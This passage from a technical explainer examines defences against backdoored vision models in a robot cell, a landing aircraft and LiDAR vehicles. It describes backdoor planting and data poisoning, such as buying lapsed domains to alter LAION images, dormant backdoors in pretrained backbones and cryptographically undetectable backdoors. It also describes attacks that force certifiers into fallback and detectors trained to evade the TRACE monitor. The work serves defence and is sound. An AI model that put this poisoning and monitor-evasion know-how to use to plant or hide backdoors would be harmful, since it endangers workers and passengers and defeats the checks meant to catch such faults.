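| Any pixel independently, 0.00000001 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Any pixel independently, 0.001 | 0 | 8 | 12 |

Stability under brightness or contrast changes is easy to prove because a single number describes the whole change. When every pixel could change independently, the largest change for which stability was proved was about 1/400,000 of one grey level of an ordinary camera. At a quarter of a grey level, Kouvaros and colleagues could no longer prove stability for any image.

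The proofs covered more cases when only small areas around the runway points could change. With changes of up to 0.01, the network was stable on all images for areas of size 2 and on none for areas of size 64. A painted marking on the runway would change its pixels by perhaps 0.5, so these proofs would not detect a marking planted as a trigger, though they could reveal a backdoor that reacts to a slight change in overall brightness.

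Landing also doesn't require the points to stay completely still. A proof that no point moves by more than a pixel would still limit the error in the aircraft's position and might be easier to obtain.

### Bounding a pose from known geometry

Two papers from 2026 start from an object whose exact shape is known, such as a runway marking or a road sign. *Perception with Guarantees*, by Ladner, Shoukry and Althoff, calculates the camera's pose without a trained network. The method divides the possible camera poses into boxes and calculates in advance which pixels the object could cover from each box. When an image arrives, the method discards every box inconsistent with the image and narrows the rest using the positions of the object's corners. As long as the assumptions hold, the true pose is always in the remaining set.

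In 100 simulated runway images and 138 real images of a road sign, the set always contained the true pose. The real images came from an event-based camera, which records changes in brightness and detects edges well. The method took 2.1 to 3.4 seconds per image on average, during which an aircraft landing at 70 metres a second travels about 150 to 240 metres. The paper's conclusion gives the time as "just over a second".

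On cleaned-up images of the sign, the set filled on average 1.17% of the space of possible poses. Because a pose has six dimensions, a set this small can still leave a wide range in each one. If the method narrowed all six equally, each would still have 48% of its original range, or about half a metre for a position range of one metre. The real sets may be narrower in some directions and wider in others.

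Such a set could expose a planted error in a separate pose network. If the network reports a pose outside the set, either the network is wrong or one of the assumptions has failed. The calculation uses no training images, so an attacker cannot poison it through them. The check would miss an error that stays within the set.

The assumptions are demanding. The object has to be fully visible, its edges have to appear in the image, and no more than a set number of pixels may be wrong. For the sign, Ladner and colleagues allowed 3,072 wrong pixels, about the area of a 55-by-55 patch. They acknowledge that an attacker can also manipulate the object itself. If someone repaints the runway marking at a different size, the method's assumption about its size is false and the guarantee no longer holds.

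Santa Cruz, Elfar and Shoukry (2026), in *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models*, use a neural network as the estimator and train it on images calculated from the object's geometry. They then bound its error over a whole region of poses:

$$\lVert \text{error} \rVert \le (\delta + \eta)(L_{\triangleleft} L_{\triangleright} + 1) + L_{\triangleright}\sqrt{n} + \epsilon$$

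The network's sensitivity, $L_{\triangleright}$, is the most its output can change per unit of change in the image, and $n$ is the number of wrong pixels. The largest error on a grid of test poses with spacing $\eta$ is $\epsilon$. Poses up to $\delta$ apart may look identical, and $L_{\triangleleft}$ is how fast the image changes as the camera moves.

This kind of bound could expose a planted error directly, because an engineer can calculate $L_{\triangleright}$ and $\epsilon$ from the delivered network without knowing who trained it. Suppose the other terms add up to 0.2 metres and the engineer wants to rule out a one-metre error from any trigger of up to 400 pixels. The sensitivity must then be below 0.8/20, or 0.04 metres per unit. A backdoor that shifts the position by a metre when 400 pixels change requires a sensitivity of at least 0.05, so a network containing one would fail. A clean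 network might also fail and have to be retrained to be less sensitive. The bound does not cover larger objects that block the view.

However, the proof has a gap because it treats $L_{\triangleleft}$ as a finite number. The images contain only black and white pixels, so any two different images differ by at least one whole pixel. If $L_{\triangleleft}$ were finite, all poses close enough together would have to produce identical images, and moving in small steps would then give the same image for every pose in the region. A repaired bound could instead count how many pixels can flip between neighbouring grid poses. Santa Cruz and colleagues also estimate $\delta$ from a finite sample of poses, so that part of the guarantee is based on testing.

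Neither method helps with the worker in the robot cell, because a human body has no fixed outline, but both methods could bound the position of a parts bin with a printed marker.

### Attacks on the certifier

Attackers can also target the certifier. Lorenz and colleagues distinguish between certifying a model on a set of test images before delivery and certifying each answer during operation. A system that certifies each answer abstains when it has no certificate and switches to a fallback, such as a human operator or a simpler method.

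In one study, backdoors left a model's answers unchanged but made them impossible to certify when the trigger was in view. With 1% poisoned data, the share of certifiable answers fell by up to 95 percentage points. The certifier made no mistake, but its score on clean images before delivery reveals no more about the trigger than clean accuracy does.

Certifying during operation prevents the false sense of security, but it lets the attacker force the system into its fallback. In the robot cell, the arm would stop whenever the badge wearer walked in, and a supervisor might be tempted to switch off the certifier. For an aircraft about to land, the fallback may be a go-around, and a trigger on the runway would cause another go-around at the next approach. Lorenz and colleagues adapted existing backdoor defences to attacks of this kind and found that the defences had little or no effect.

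### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Better methods might shrink these gaps, but some of them can't be closed. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that a dishonest training company can plant backdoors that no efficient test will find. In the paper's example, a bank pays a company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company keeps a secret key that lets it change a few digits of any application so that the classifier approves it.

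They call a backdoor undetectable if, for every efficient test $A$,

$$\big|\Pr[A(\tilde{h}) = 1] - \Pr[A(h) = 1]\big| \approx 0$$

where $h$ is an honestly trained model and $\tilde{h}$ is a backdoored one. In other words, the test flags both equally often. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size.

A backdoor can be added to any model by hiding in it a check for a digital signature, a code that proves who sent a message. A customer who can only feed in inputs and read the answers would have to forge a signature to find an input on which the backdoored model differs from the original. The proof doesn't cover a customer who examines the model's weights or code.

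Another construction withstands inspection even by a customer who has the weights and the training data. It applies to random Fourier features, a method that passes the data through a layer of random weights and trains only the last layer. The company runs the correct algorithm on the correct data but draws the random numbers from a distribution with a hidden pattern. Telling these numbers from truly random ones would require solving a lattice problem that cryptographers believe to be intractable. Goldwasser and colleagues prove a similar result for networks with one hidden layer under a different hardness assumption.

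The theorem also limits certificates. A sound verifier would never certify that a backdoored model is free of this weakness, because the claim would be false. If the verifier were also efficient and could certify honest models, its answers would distinguish them from backdoored ones, which the theorem rules out. Any sound and efficient verifier must therefore fail to certify nearly all honest models of this kind.

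Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that anyone who uses a classifier from an untrusted trainer has to assume the risk of a backdoor. This follows for the model families in their proofs if the cryptographic assumptions hold. Their proofs don't cover the deep networks used in pose estimation when the customer can inspect the weights. Their attacker also controls the training, whereas the badge came in through poisoned images. They say existing statistical defences suggest that poisoning would probably not produce an undetectable backdoor.

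A signature check would also be hard to trigger with a physical object, because the signature has to match exactly and camera noise changes the pixel values in every photograph. The threat is more realistic if the attacker can alter the image file between the camera and the model.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Since detection can fail, Goldwasser and colleagues considered ways to neutralise undetected backdoors. A customer could supply the random numbers for training and require a mathematical proof that the company ran the training program correctly. This would block the construction that tampers only with randomness, but producing the proof takes much more computing than the training. The proof also doesn't help a customer who relies on the company to choose the data and design the model. The factory could get much of the benefit by training the estimator itself with its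 own random numbers, though poisoned images would remain a problem.

Further training on the customer's own data is cheaper, but Goldwasser and colleagues show that their signature backdoors can survive it.

A customer can also run the model on several copies of each input, each with different random noise, and combine the answers. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that this can neutralise a backdoor if the customer knows a limit on how much the trigger changes the input. An attacker who knows the noise level can choose a larger trigger, and noise strong enough to hide that trigger may make the model useless on ordinary inputs.

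Xiang and colleagues tried this against WaNet, an attack that warps each image slightly and that their detector can't find. They took a majority vote over 1,024 noisy copies of each image, and the attack success rate dropped quickly while accuracy on ordinary images barely changed. Noise therefore helps against faint triggers, and the certified detector helps against small triggers that survive noise. The badge is large and would have to survive noise to work in a factory, so it could get past both defences.

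## What can data records, runtime monitors and redundancy add?

Even if scanners and proofs miss the badge backdoor, the factory can gather other evidence without finding the trigger inside the model. The planted rule must have entered the estimator from somewhere, so the factory can gather evidence about where its images and weights came from. The arm must move before anyone gets hurt, so the factory can also gather evidence about how the cell behaves when the estimator is wrong.

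### Buying a share of a dataset

Many large image collections are lists of web addresses. LAION-400M, for example, has about 400 million addresses with captions, and each user downloads the pictures from the websites that host them. When the owner of a website stops paying for its domain name, anyone can buy the name and put a different picture at the old address.

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) calculated in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that an attacker could have gained control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, about 40,000 pictures, for $60 in 2023. They bought six lapsed domains for each of ten datasets and logged the requests. More than 800 downloads requested pictures from these domains. The researchers returned an error message each time, but could have returned pictures of their choice.

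The researchers simulated the damage on their own computers. They replaced 1,000 pictures in LAION-400M, or 0.00025% of the collection, left the captions alone and trained a model that matches pictures with text. The attack made the model misclassify one photograph as the attacker wanted in 60% of cases. It changes the answer only for that photograph and has no trigger that someone could carry into a new scene, so it is not a backdoor. The result shows that altering a tiny fraction of the pictures can change a large model, but not that an attacker could make a badge work as a trigger for 60 dollars.

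An attacker who buys a domain also controls only the images. The badge attack needs false distance labels, so it would require access to the labelling as well. Gulyás's attack on head-pose models worked with correct labels, but he had to alter more than a quarter of the training images.

Carlini and colleagues looked for signs that someone had already poisoned an image dataset by buying a domain that hosted some of its pictures. In CC3M, a collection of 3.3 million pictures, they found one domain that had changed owners and now served different pictures, but the new owner was only showing advertisements. They found no such domain in LAION-400M. They searched for changes of ownership, so they would have missed an attacker who broke into a website without buying it.

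The factory photographs its own workers, so none of this affects its 20,000 images directly. This could still affect the downloaded network that the factory starts from.

### A backdoor that appears after adaptation

A backbone is a large pre-trained network on which developers build other models. In *BadBone*, Yang, Wen and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor in backbones. The backdoor stays inactive until a customer adapts the network through prompt learning, which leaves its weights unchanged. The customer trains a border of pixels to add around every image and reassigns the network's existing outputs to new classes, so that "goldfish" might mean "car". The attacker simulates this adaptation while planting the backdoor, so the trigger works only when a border like the customer's is also present.

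The trigger was a white square covering 0.2% of the image. After adaptation, it succeeded in 96.92% to 99.19% of cases on three image collections with ResNet50, a widely used backbone. Without a border, the backdoored backbones gave the attacker's class for 0.10% of triggered images, the same as clean ones. This is about the rate expected by chance with 1,000 possible classes.

The scanners Neural Cleanse and ABS rated all six backdoored models they examined as clean. Yang and colleagues ran these scanners on the adapted models, with the border in place, so the backdoor's dormancy before adaptation doesn't explain the result. Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model*, a news report on their paper, gives that explanation, and Yang and colleagues give a similar one. A customer should still scan again after adapting a model, but doing so would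 not have exposed this backdoor.

Accuracy gave better clues. ResNet50's accuracy on its original task fell from 76.15% to about 72%, which a customer could notice because the clean network's accuracy is public. Its accuracy on the customer's task, sorting small photographs into ten classes, rose from 51.58% to 91.04% because the attacker had already trained the backbone on similar photographs. A customer who picked a backbone by its accuracy on that task would therefore choose the backdoored one.

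The attacker has to guess the customer's task fairly well. When Yang and colleagues prepared the attack with photographs of faces and then adapted the backbone to everyday objects, the trigger worked 79.26% of the time, but accuracy on images without the trigger was 11.50%, close to chance. The customer also has to use the mapping between old and new classes that the attacker recommends. All the tests were on classification, so they don't show that the method works on a pose estimator. Help Net Security reports no known use of the attack in deployed systems.

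### What a record can establish

A cryptographic hash is a short code computed from a file, and any change to the file changes the code. If a dataset's compilers publish a hash for each picture, a downloader can discard every picture that no longer matches. Carlini and colleagues recommended this against the domain attack, and it stops the attack completely if the pictures were clean when the compilers computed the hashes.

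A strict check can discard most of a dataset collected from the open web. Of the 3.3 million pictures in CC3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the copies from 2018. The check would therefore discard 62% of the pictures still online, although most of those had probably changed for harmless reasons, such as resizing. A perceptual hash would keep more of them because it tolerates small changes, but an attacker can craft a picture that passes it.

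People also have to check the hashes. Two older face datasets came with them, but when Carlini and colleagues examined the six most popular download programs for each, only one program per dataset verified the hashes. After their warning, the maintainers of six datasets published hashes.

The factory has an easier task because its own images should not change. The cameras can compute a hash when they store an image, and the labelling software can record who entered each distance. Neither step helps if the attacker is the person entering the labels. Similarly, a hash of the downloaded backbone shows only that the factory has the file the publisher released, so it does not help if the publisher planted the backdoor.

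Records become more useful once someone has found a problem. If an auditor finds one badge image with a false distance, and the records identify who labelled it, the factory can withdraw everything that person labelled, which will probably remove the other 199 poisoned images.

A record of the training data can also be used to test the model. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift*, compared the mix of classes in a detector's raw predictions with the mix in its training data, and classified 288 clean and backdoored detectors with an average accuracy of 96.99%. They chose the alarm threshold that worked best on those same detectors, so a buyer should expect somewhat lower accuracy. The method can't check an estimator that detects only people, because such an estimator has only one class.

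### Why a 5% poisoning rate is easier to find

The rule of three gives the number of randomly chosen distances an auditor has to remeasure for a 95% chance of including a poisoned image. The table uses illustrative values of one minute per measurement and honest mistakes in 1% of labels.

| Poisoning rate | Where it occurred | Images to check | Honest mistakes in the sample | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
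| 5% | Lowest rate in 6DAttack | 59 | Fewer than 1 | 1 hour |
| 1% | Invented robot cell | 299 | 3 | 5 hours |
| 0.08% | Attack that makes people vanish on COCO | 3,700 | 37 | 62 hours |
| 0.00025% | Altered pictures in LAION-400M | 1.2 million | 12,000 | 20,000 hours |

Each sample contains about three poisoned images on average. At a poisoning rate of 5%, the auditor finds three false labels and almost no other errors. Each false label is a metre off, and all three images show the same badge. At 0.08%, the sample also contains 37 ordinary labelling mistakes, so someone has to compare all 40 images to notice that three share a badge. At the lowest rate, even a reviewer who never got tired would effectively be unable to pick out the poisoned images from the ordinary mistakes.

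The factory can do better than a random sample if it has a second estimator trained on images from a different source. It runs this estimator on the supplier's 20,000 images and lists those where the estimate and the label differ by more than half a metre. Suppose the second estimator makes errors of this size on 1% of images. The list then contains about 200 correctly labelled images and nearly all of the 200 poisoned ones. A reviewer can check 400 images in less than seven hours, whereas measuring all 20,000 again would take 333 hours. At a poisoning rate of 0.08%, the list would contain only 16 poisoned images among about 200 others, but it would still be short enough to review.

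Simple filters, such as checks on bone length and acceleration, are weaker. They would have passed the poisoned movements of Xu and colleagues because the false paths came from real people. Gulyás's images would pass the comparison with a second estimator because their labels are correct and agree with its estimates.

A filter that removes most of the poisoned images may not remove the backdoor. If it finds 180 of the 200, the remaining 20 are 0.1% of the data. Coster's moving checkerboard trigger failed almost completely with 0.3% of the data poisoned, but Zhang, Fan and colleagues made a model miss people with only 0.08%. The factory can find out whether the backdoor remains by retraining the estimator, printing the badge it has found and testing the new estimator with it.

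Repeated training tests for different things depending on what the factory changes. If the factory repeats the supplier's training exactly and gets a model that behaves differently, someone may have altered the delivered file after training, as Younesi and colleagues did with their robot controller. If the training images are poisoned, repeating the training reproduces the backdoor, even from different random starting weights, as in the *SecureGaze* experiments.

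To test the data, the factory has to hold some of it out of training. If five contractors supplied the images, it can train five estimators, each without one contractor's images, and run each on the images it has not seen. If one contractor planted the badge, the outputs of the estimator trained without that contractor's images will differ from the false labels. This takes five training runs and fails if two contractors worked together or if all five estimators start from the same poisoned backbone.

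### Checking each image during operation

A runtime monitor looks for a trigger while the machine is working. It only has to decide whether the current input is suspicious, not search through every possible trigger.

TRACE, from Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models*, checks the input images of an object detector. It needs no access to the weights or the training data, and it tests for two effects:

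- **Objects that appear.** The monitor blends 30 different background pictures faintly into the camera image and runs the detector on each version. Confidence in an ordinary object rises and falls with the background, since detectors partly rely on context, such as a road beneath a car. Confidence in a planted object hardly changes.
- **Objects that vanish.** The monitor pastes a picture of a stop sign at many places in the image. A detector normally recognises it everywhere. Near a trigger that suppresses detections, its confidence drops sharply, and when the sign covers the trigger, the missing objects reappear.

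Real stop signs also produce steady confidence, so the monitor compares suspicious objects with reference pictures of their class before it raises an alarm.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested TRACE on 42 backdoored detectors with seven kinds of attack. It distinguished triggered images from clean ones with an average AUC of 0.897. Its average F1 score, which combines the share of triggered images found with the share of alarms that are correct, was 0.880. It did worst, with an AUC between 0.75 and 0.85, on attacks that used two ordinary objects together as the trigger, such as a person with an umbrella.

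The TRACE paper also reports tests on object detectors trained to evade TRACE. For an attack that makes false objects appear, the strongest such training lowered TRACE's AUC from 0.94 to 0.62, while the attack success rate fell from 97.5% to 73.3%. The paper presents this trade-off as resistance to adaptive attacks. For someone standing next to a robot, however, a trigger that works 73.3% of the time and usually escapes the monitor is worse than one that works 97.5% of the time but is usually caught.

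TRACE would need changes to handle the badge, because it uses the confidence attached to each detected object, and a pose estimator can place a body in the wrong position with full confidence. A modified monitor could cover parts of the image one at a time and check whether the person's estimated position jumps. Covering the badge should shift that estimate a metre closer to the arm. It is unknown how often this would work.

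Speed is another obstacle, because TRACE runs the detector about 80 times per image with the recommended settings. If each run takes 10 milliseconds and the runs happen one after another, the check takes 0.8 seconds. A worker walking at 1.6 metres a second covers about 1.3 metres in that time. In the invented cell, the distances at which the arm slows and stops are only 0.7 metres apart.

### Watching activations

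Monitors that read the network's activations can be much faster because they use values the network has already calculated. *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space* tested this on its grid-world agent, which has to avoid squares of lava. The trigger, a cross of lava squares that looked like part of the game, made the agent walk into the lava. The researchers recorded 64 neurons during 10,000 runs without the trigger and trained simple classifiers to recognise abnormal values. At best, the classifiers detected 92% of triggered runs, with 3% false alarms.

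The researchers first tried an older defence, which removes unusual elements from the input before the agent acts on it. In the video game Breakout, it removed a white square from the corner of the screen but left a missing-brick trigger, because missing bricks are normal in that game. Computing what counted as normal also took several days. A badge on overalls is more like the missing brick than the white square, because it is also normal in its setting.

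The 92% and 3% are shares of whole runs, so an alarm would count as a detection even if it came after the worker had reached the arm, too late to protect anyone. The game is also far simpler than a factory, where new clothing or changing light would produce unfamiliar activations every day.

Many runtime monitors don't look for triggers. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) describes one for a self-parking car. A hazard analysis identifies conditions that degrade the object detector, such as fog, rain and poor light, and the monitor calculates a confidence score from measurements of those conditions. In the robot cell, such a monitor would help with glare, but it would report high confidence for a badge wearer in good light.

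### False alarms per day

At 30 images a second, one camera running continuously produces 2,592,000 images a day. TRACE's published results don't include detection rates at fixed false-alarm rates, but those rates can be estimated from its AUC if the scores of clean and triggered images follow bell curves of equal width. The estimates apply to TRACE's own task, and detection would probably be worse in the cell.

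| False alarms per clean image | False alarms per day, one camera | Triggered images detected |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 129,600 | 56% |
| 1% | 25,920 | 30% |
| 0.1% | 2,592 | 10% |
| 1 in 2.6 million | 1 | Less than 0.1% |

No factory could run a cell that stopped 25,920 times a day. There would be fewer separate stops, because successive images are nearly identical and a shiny vest might set off the monitor for an entire visit, but the arm would still be stopped for much of the day.

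The engineers could require three suspicious images in a row. If false alarms were independent, a 1% rate would fall to one in a million, or about 2.6 a day. But a vest that causes a false alarm in one image will probably cause one in the next two, so the real number is between 2.6 and thousands a day. The engineers can only find it by running a trial in the cell. Waiting for two more images also takes 0.07 seconds, during which the worker moves 11 centimetres.

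A monitor that evaluates whole visits produces a more manageable number of false alarms. With ten visits an hour, a 3% false-alarm rate means about seven a day. If a badge wearer comes in once a week, operators will see about 50 false alarms for each real one and may learn to dismiss them. A mild, automatic response is therefore better. The controller could withdraw permission for full speed until the person leaves, which slightly reduces production and doesn't depend on anyone's judgement.

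### A second channel

A second way to measure distance protects the worker even if nobody notices the trigger. A light curtain, for example, is a row of light beams across the open side of the cell, and the arm stops when something interrupts a beam. It has no training data to poison. But it also stops the arm for every delivery, and speed and separation monitoring is supposed to avoid frequent stops. Nor can it tell whether someone who has walked through is still inside, so the factory also needs a floor scanner or a manual restart.

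The controller also needs the right rule for when sensors disagree. Suppose the estimator places the badge wearer at 1.6 metres and a laser scanner measures 0.6 metres. A controller that averages the two gets 1.1 metres and slows the arm but doesn't stop it. A controller that uses the smaller distance stops it. With this second rule, an error in either sensor can stop the arm needlessly, but if one sensor misses a person, the controller still responds to the other's measurement.

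A geometric check using the cameras already in the cell costs less than a scanner. The controller calculates where a body at the reported position should appear in each camera's image and compares this with the outline of whatever differs from a picture of the empty cell. For a camera four metres away and looking from the side, a one-metre error shifts the body by about 14 degrees, which is easy to see. The comparison uses no trained network, but the moving arm, shadows and changes in lighting will disturb the outlines. If a camera has been knocked out of place, both the estimate and the check will be wrong.

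### What independence requires

If two estimators without a backdoor each report a person within reach as out of reach 1% of the time, and their errors are independent, both will do so in one image in 10,000. Now suppose two teams trained their estimators on the same 20,000 images, including the 200 with the badge. If each estimator is wrong in 96% of images with the badge, both are wrong in at least 92% of them, however different the networks are. The second estimator then adds almost no protection against the backdoor, which is what the factory installed it for.

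A shared backbone has the same effect. Yang and colleagues used a border to plant a backdoor in a network, then adapted the network with a small patch of pixels instead. The trigger still worked 97.28% of the time. Two teams could independently adapt the same downloaded network in different ways and still deliver the same fault.

Channels that seem independent can share an error through training labels. If the factory measures the training distances for its cameras with the same laser scanner that later serves as the second channel, a wrong setting in the scanner will produce the same error in both. The engineers should therefore trace each channel back to its sensors, training images, labels, pre-trained weights, calibration and software, and look for anything the channels share.

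### Fusion and the LiDAR trigger

A vehicle that uses several kinds of sensor will miss fewer objects, because accidental failures of these sensors have different causes. Khan and colleagues explain that cameras recognise objects well but work poorly in the dark, LiDAR measures distance precisely, and radar works in rain and fog.

A trigger for one sensor can fool a network that combines several. The LiDAR trigger of Chaturvedi and colleagues also worked on a network that combined LiDAR with unaltered camera images. The camera did not provide an independent check, because its data was used in the same poisoned training.

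The protection gained by combining sensors depends on when their data are merged. Khan and colleagues distinguish early fusion, which combines sensor data before a network extracts features, from late fusion, which merges the final results of separate systems. Early fusion, or any network trained jointly on both sensors, offers little protection against poisoned labels. With late fusion, a camera detector trained on other data would still report the full-sized car, and the software could detect the conflict.

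How a trigger affects late fusion depends on the merging rule. If an object counts only when the camera's box and the LiDAR's box overlap enough, a trigger that hides or shrinks one of the boxes can remove the object from the result. If a detection from either sensor is enough, hiding an object requires both sensors to miss it, but a false detection from one of them can make the car brake unnecessarily. Khan and colleagues warn that the merging rule can become a target. They simulated an attack that aimed an infrared laser at the camera while sending false LiDAR signals, and the fused system accepted an object that wasn't there. The simulation involved no poisoned model, but it shows that agreement between two sensors doesn't prove an object is real when one attacker can reach both.

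A vehicle maker can reasonably use fusion to improve ordinary performance without counting it as redundancy against backdoors. Redundancy against backdoors requires a check outside the fused network, such as a simple program that brakes when enough raw LiDAR points lie in the vehicle's path. MOBA's plate makes the network report a car as smaller than it is, but the car still reflects the laser pulses.

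### Stopping an arm and landing an aircraft

The safe response to almost any doubt in the robot cell is to stop the arm. A stopped arm can still trap a hand against the machine, so workers need a way to move it manually, and the gripper must hold its load when the power goes off. The arm should also require a deliberate restart. Otherwise, a trigger that flickers in and out of view could stop and start it while someone is reaching in. An attacker could use the badge to halt production, but that would cost money rather than injure anyone. The self-parking car is similar because it moves slowly and can stop, and its safety requirement allows contact with a pedestrian only when the car is stationary.

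An aircraft on approach can't stop, and it has fewer alternatives as it descends. Suppose a network estimates its position from runway images 30 times a second, or 1,800 times in the last minute. A monitor with a 1% false-alarm rate per image would raise an average of about 18 false alarms in that minute. If the alarms were independent and each one required a go-around, the crew would almost never land. Under the same assumptions, limiting needless go-arounds to one in 1,000 approaches would require a false-alarm rate of about one in 1.8 million images.

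Handing control to a person, the fallback suggested in the study of the lava-crossing agent, also takes time. If the pilot needs five seconds to understand the situation, the aircraft travels 350 metres and descends 18 metres. That delay is acceptable at 200 metres above the ground but not at 20.

The aircraft therefore needs another source of position already running when the doubt arises, such as radio guidance or satellite navigation. The flight computer can compare it with the camera-based position throughout the approach and stop using the camera if they differ by more than a set tolerance. The two positions have to stay separate until they have been compared, because blending them first would let a false camera position pull the combined estimate off course. Above a chosen height, a disagreement leads to a go-around, followed by an approach that doesn't use the camera.

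A trigger that becomes visible only in the last few seconds, such as a small marking near the threshold, would appear below this height. The other source then has to be accurate enough to finish the landing, or the pilot has to see the runway and land by hand. If neither is possible, only the camera is guiding the aircraft when the trigger comes into view, and the operator should not allow a landing in those conditions.
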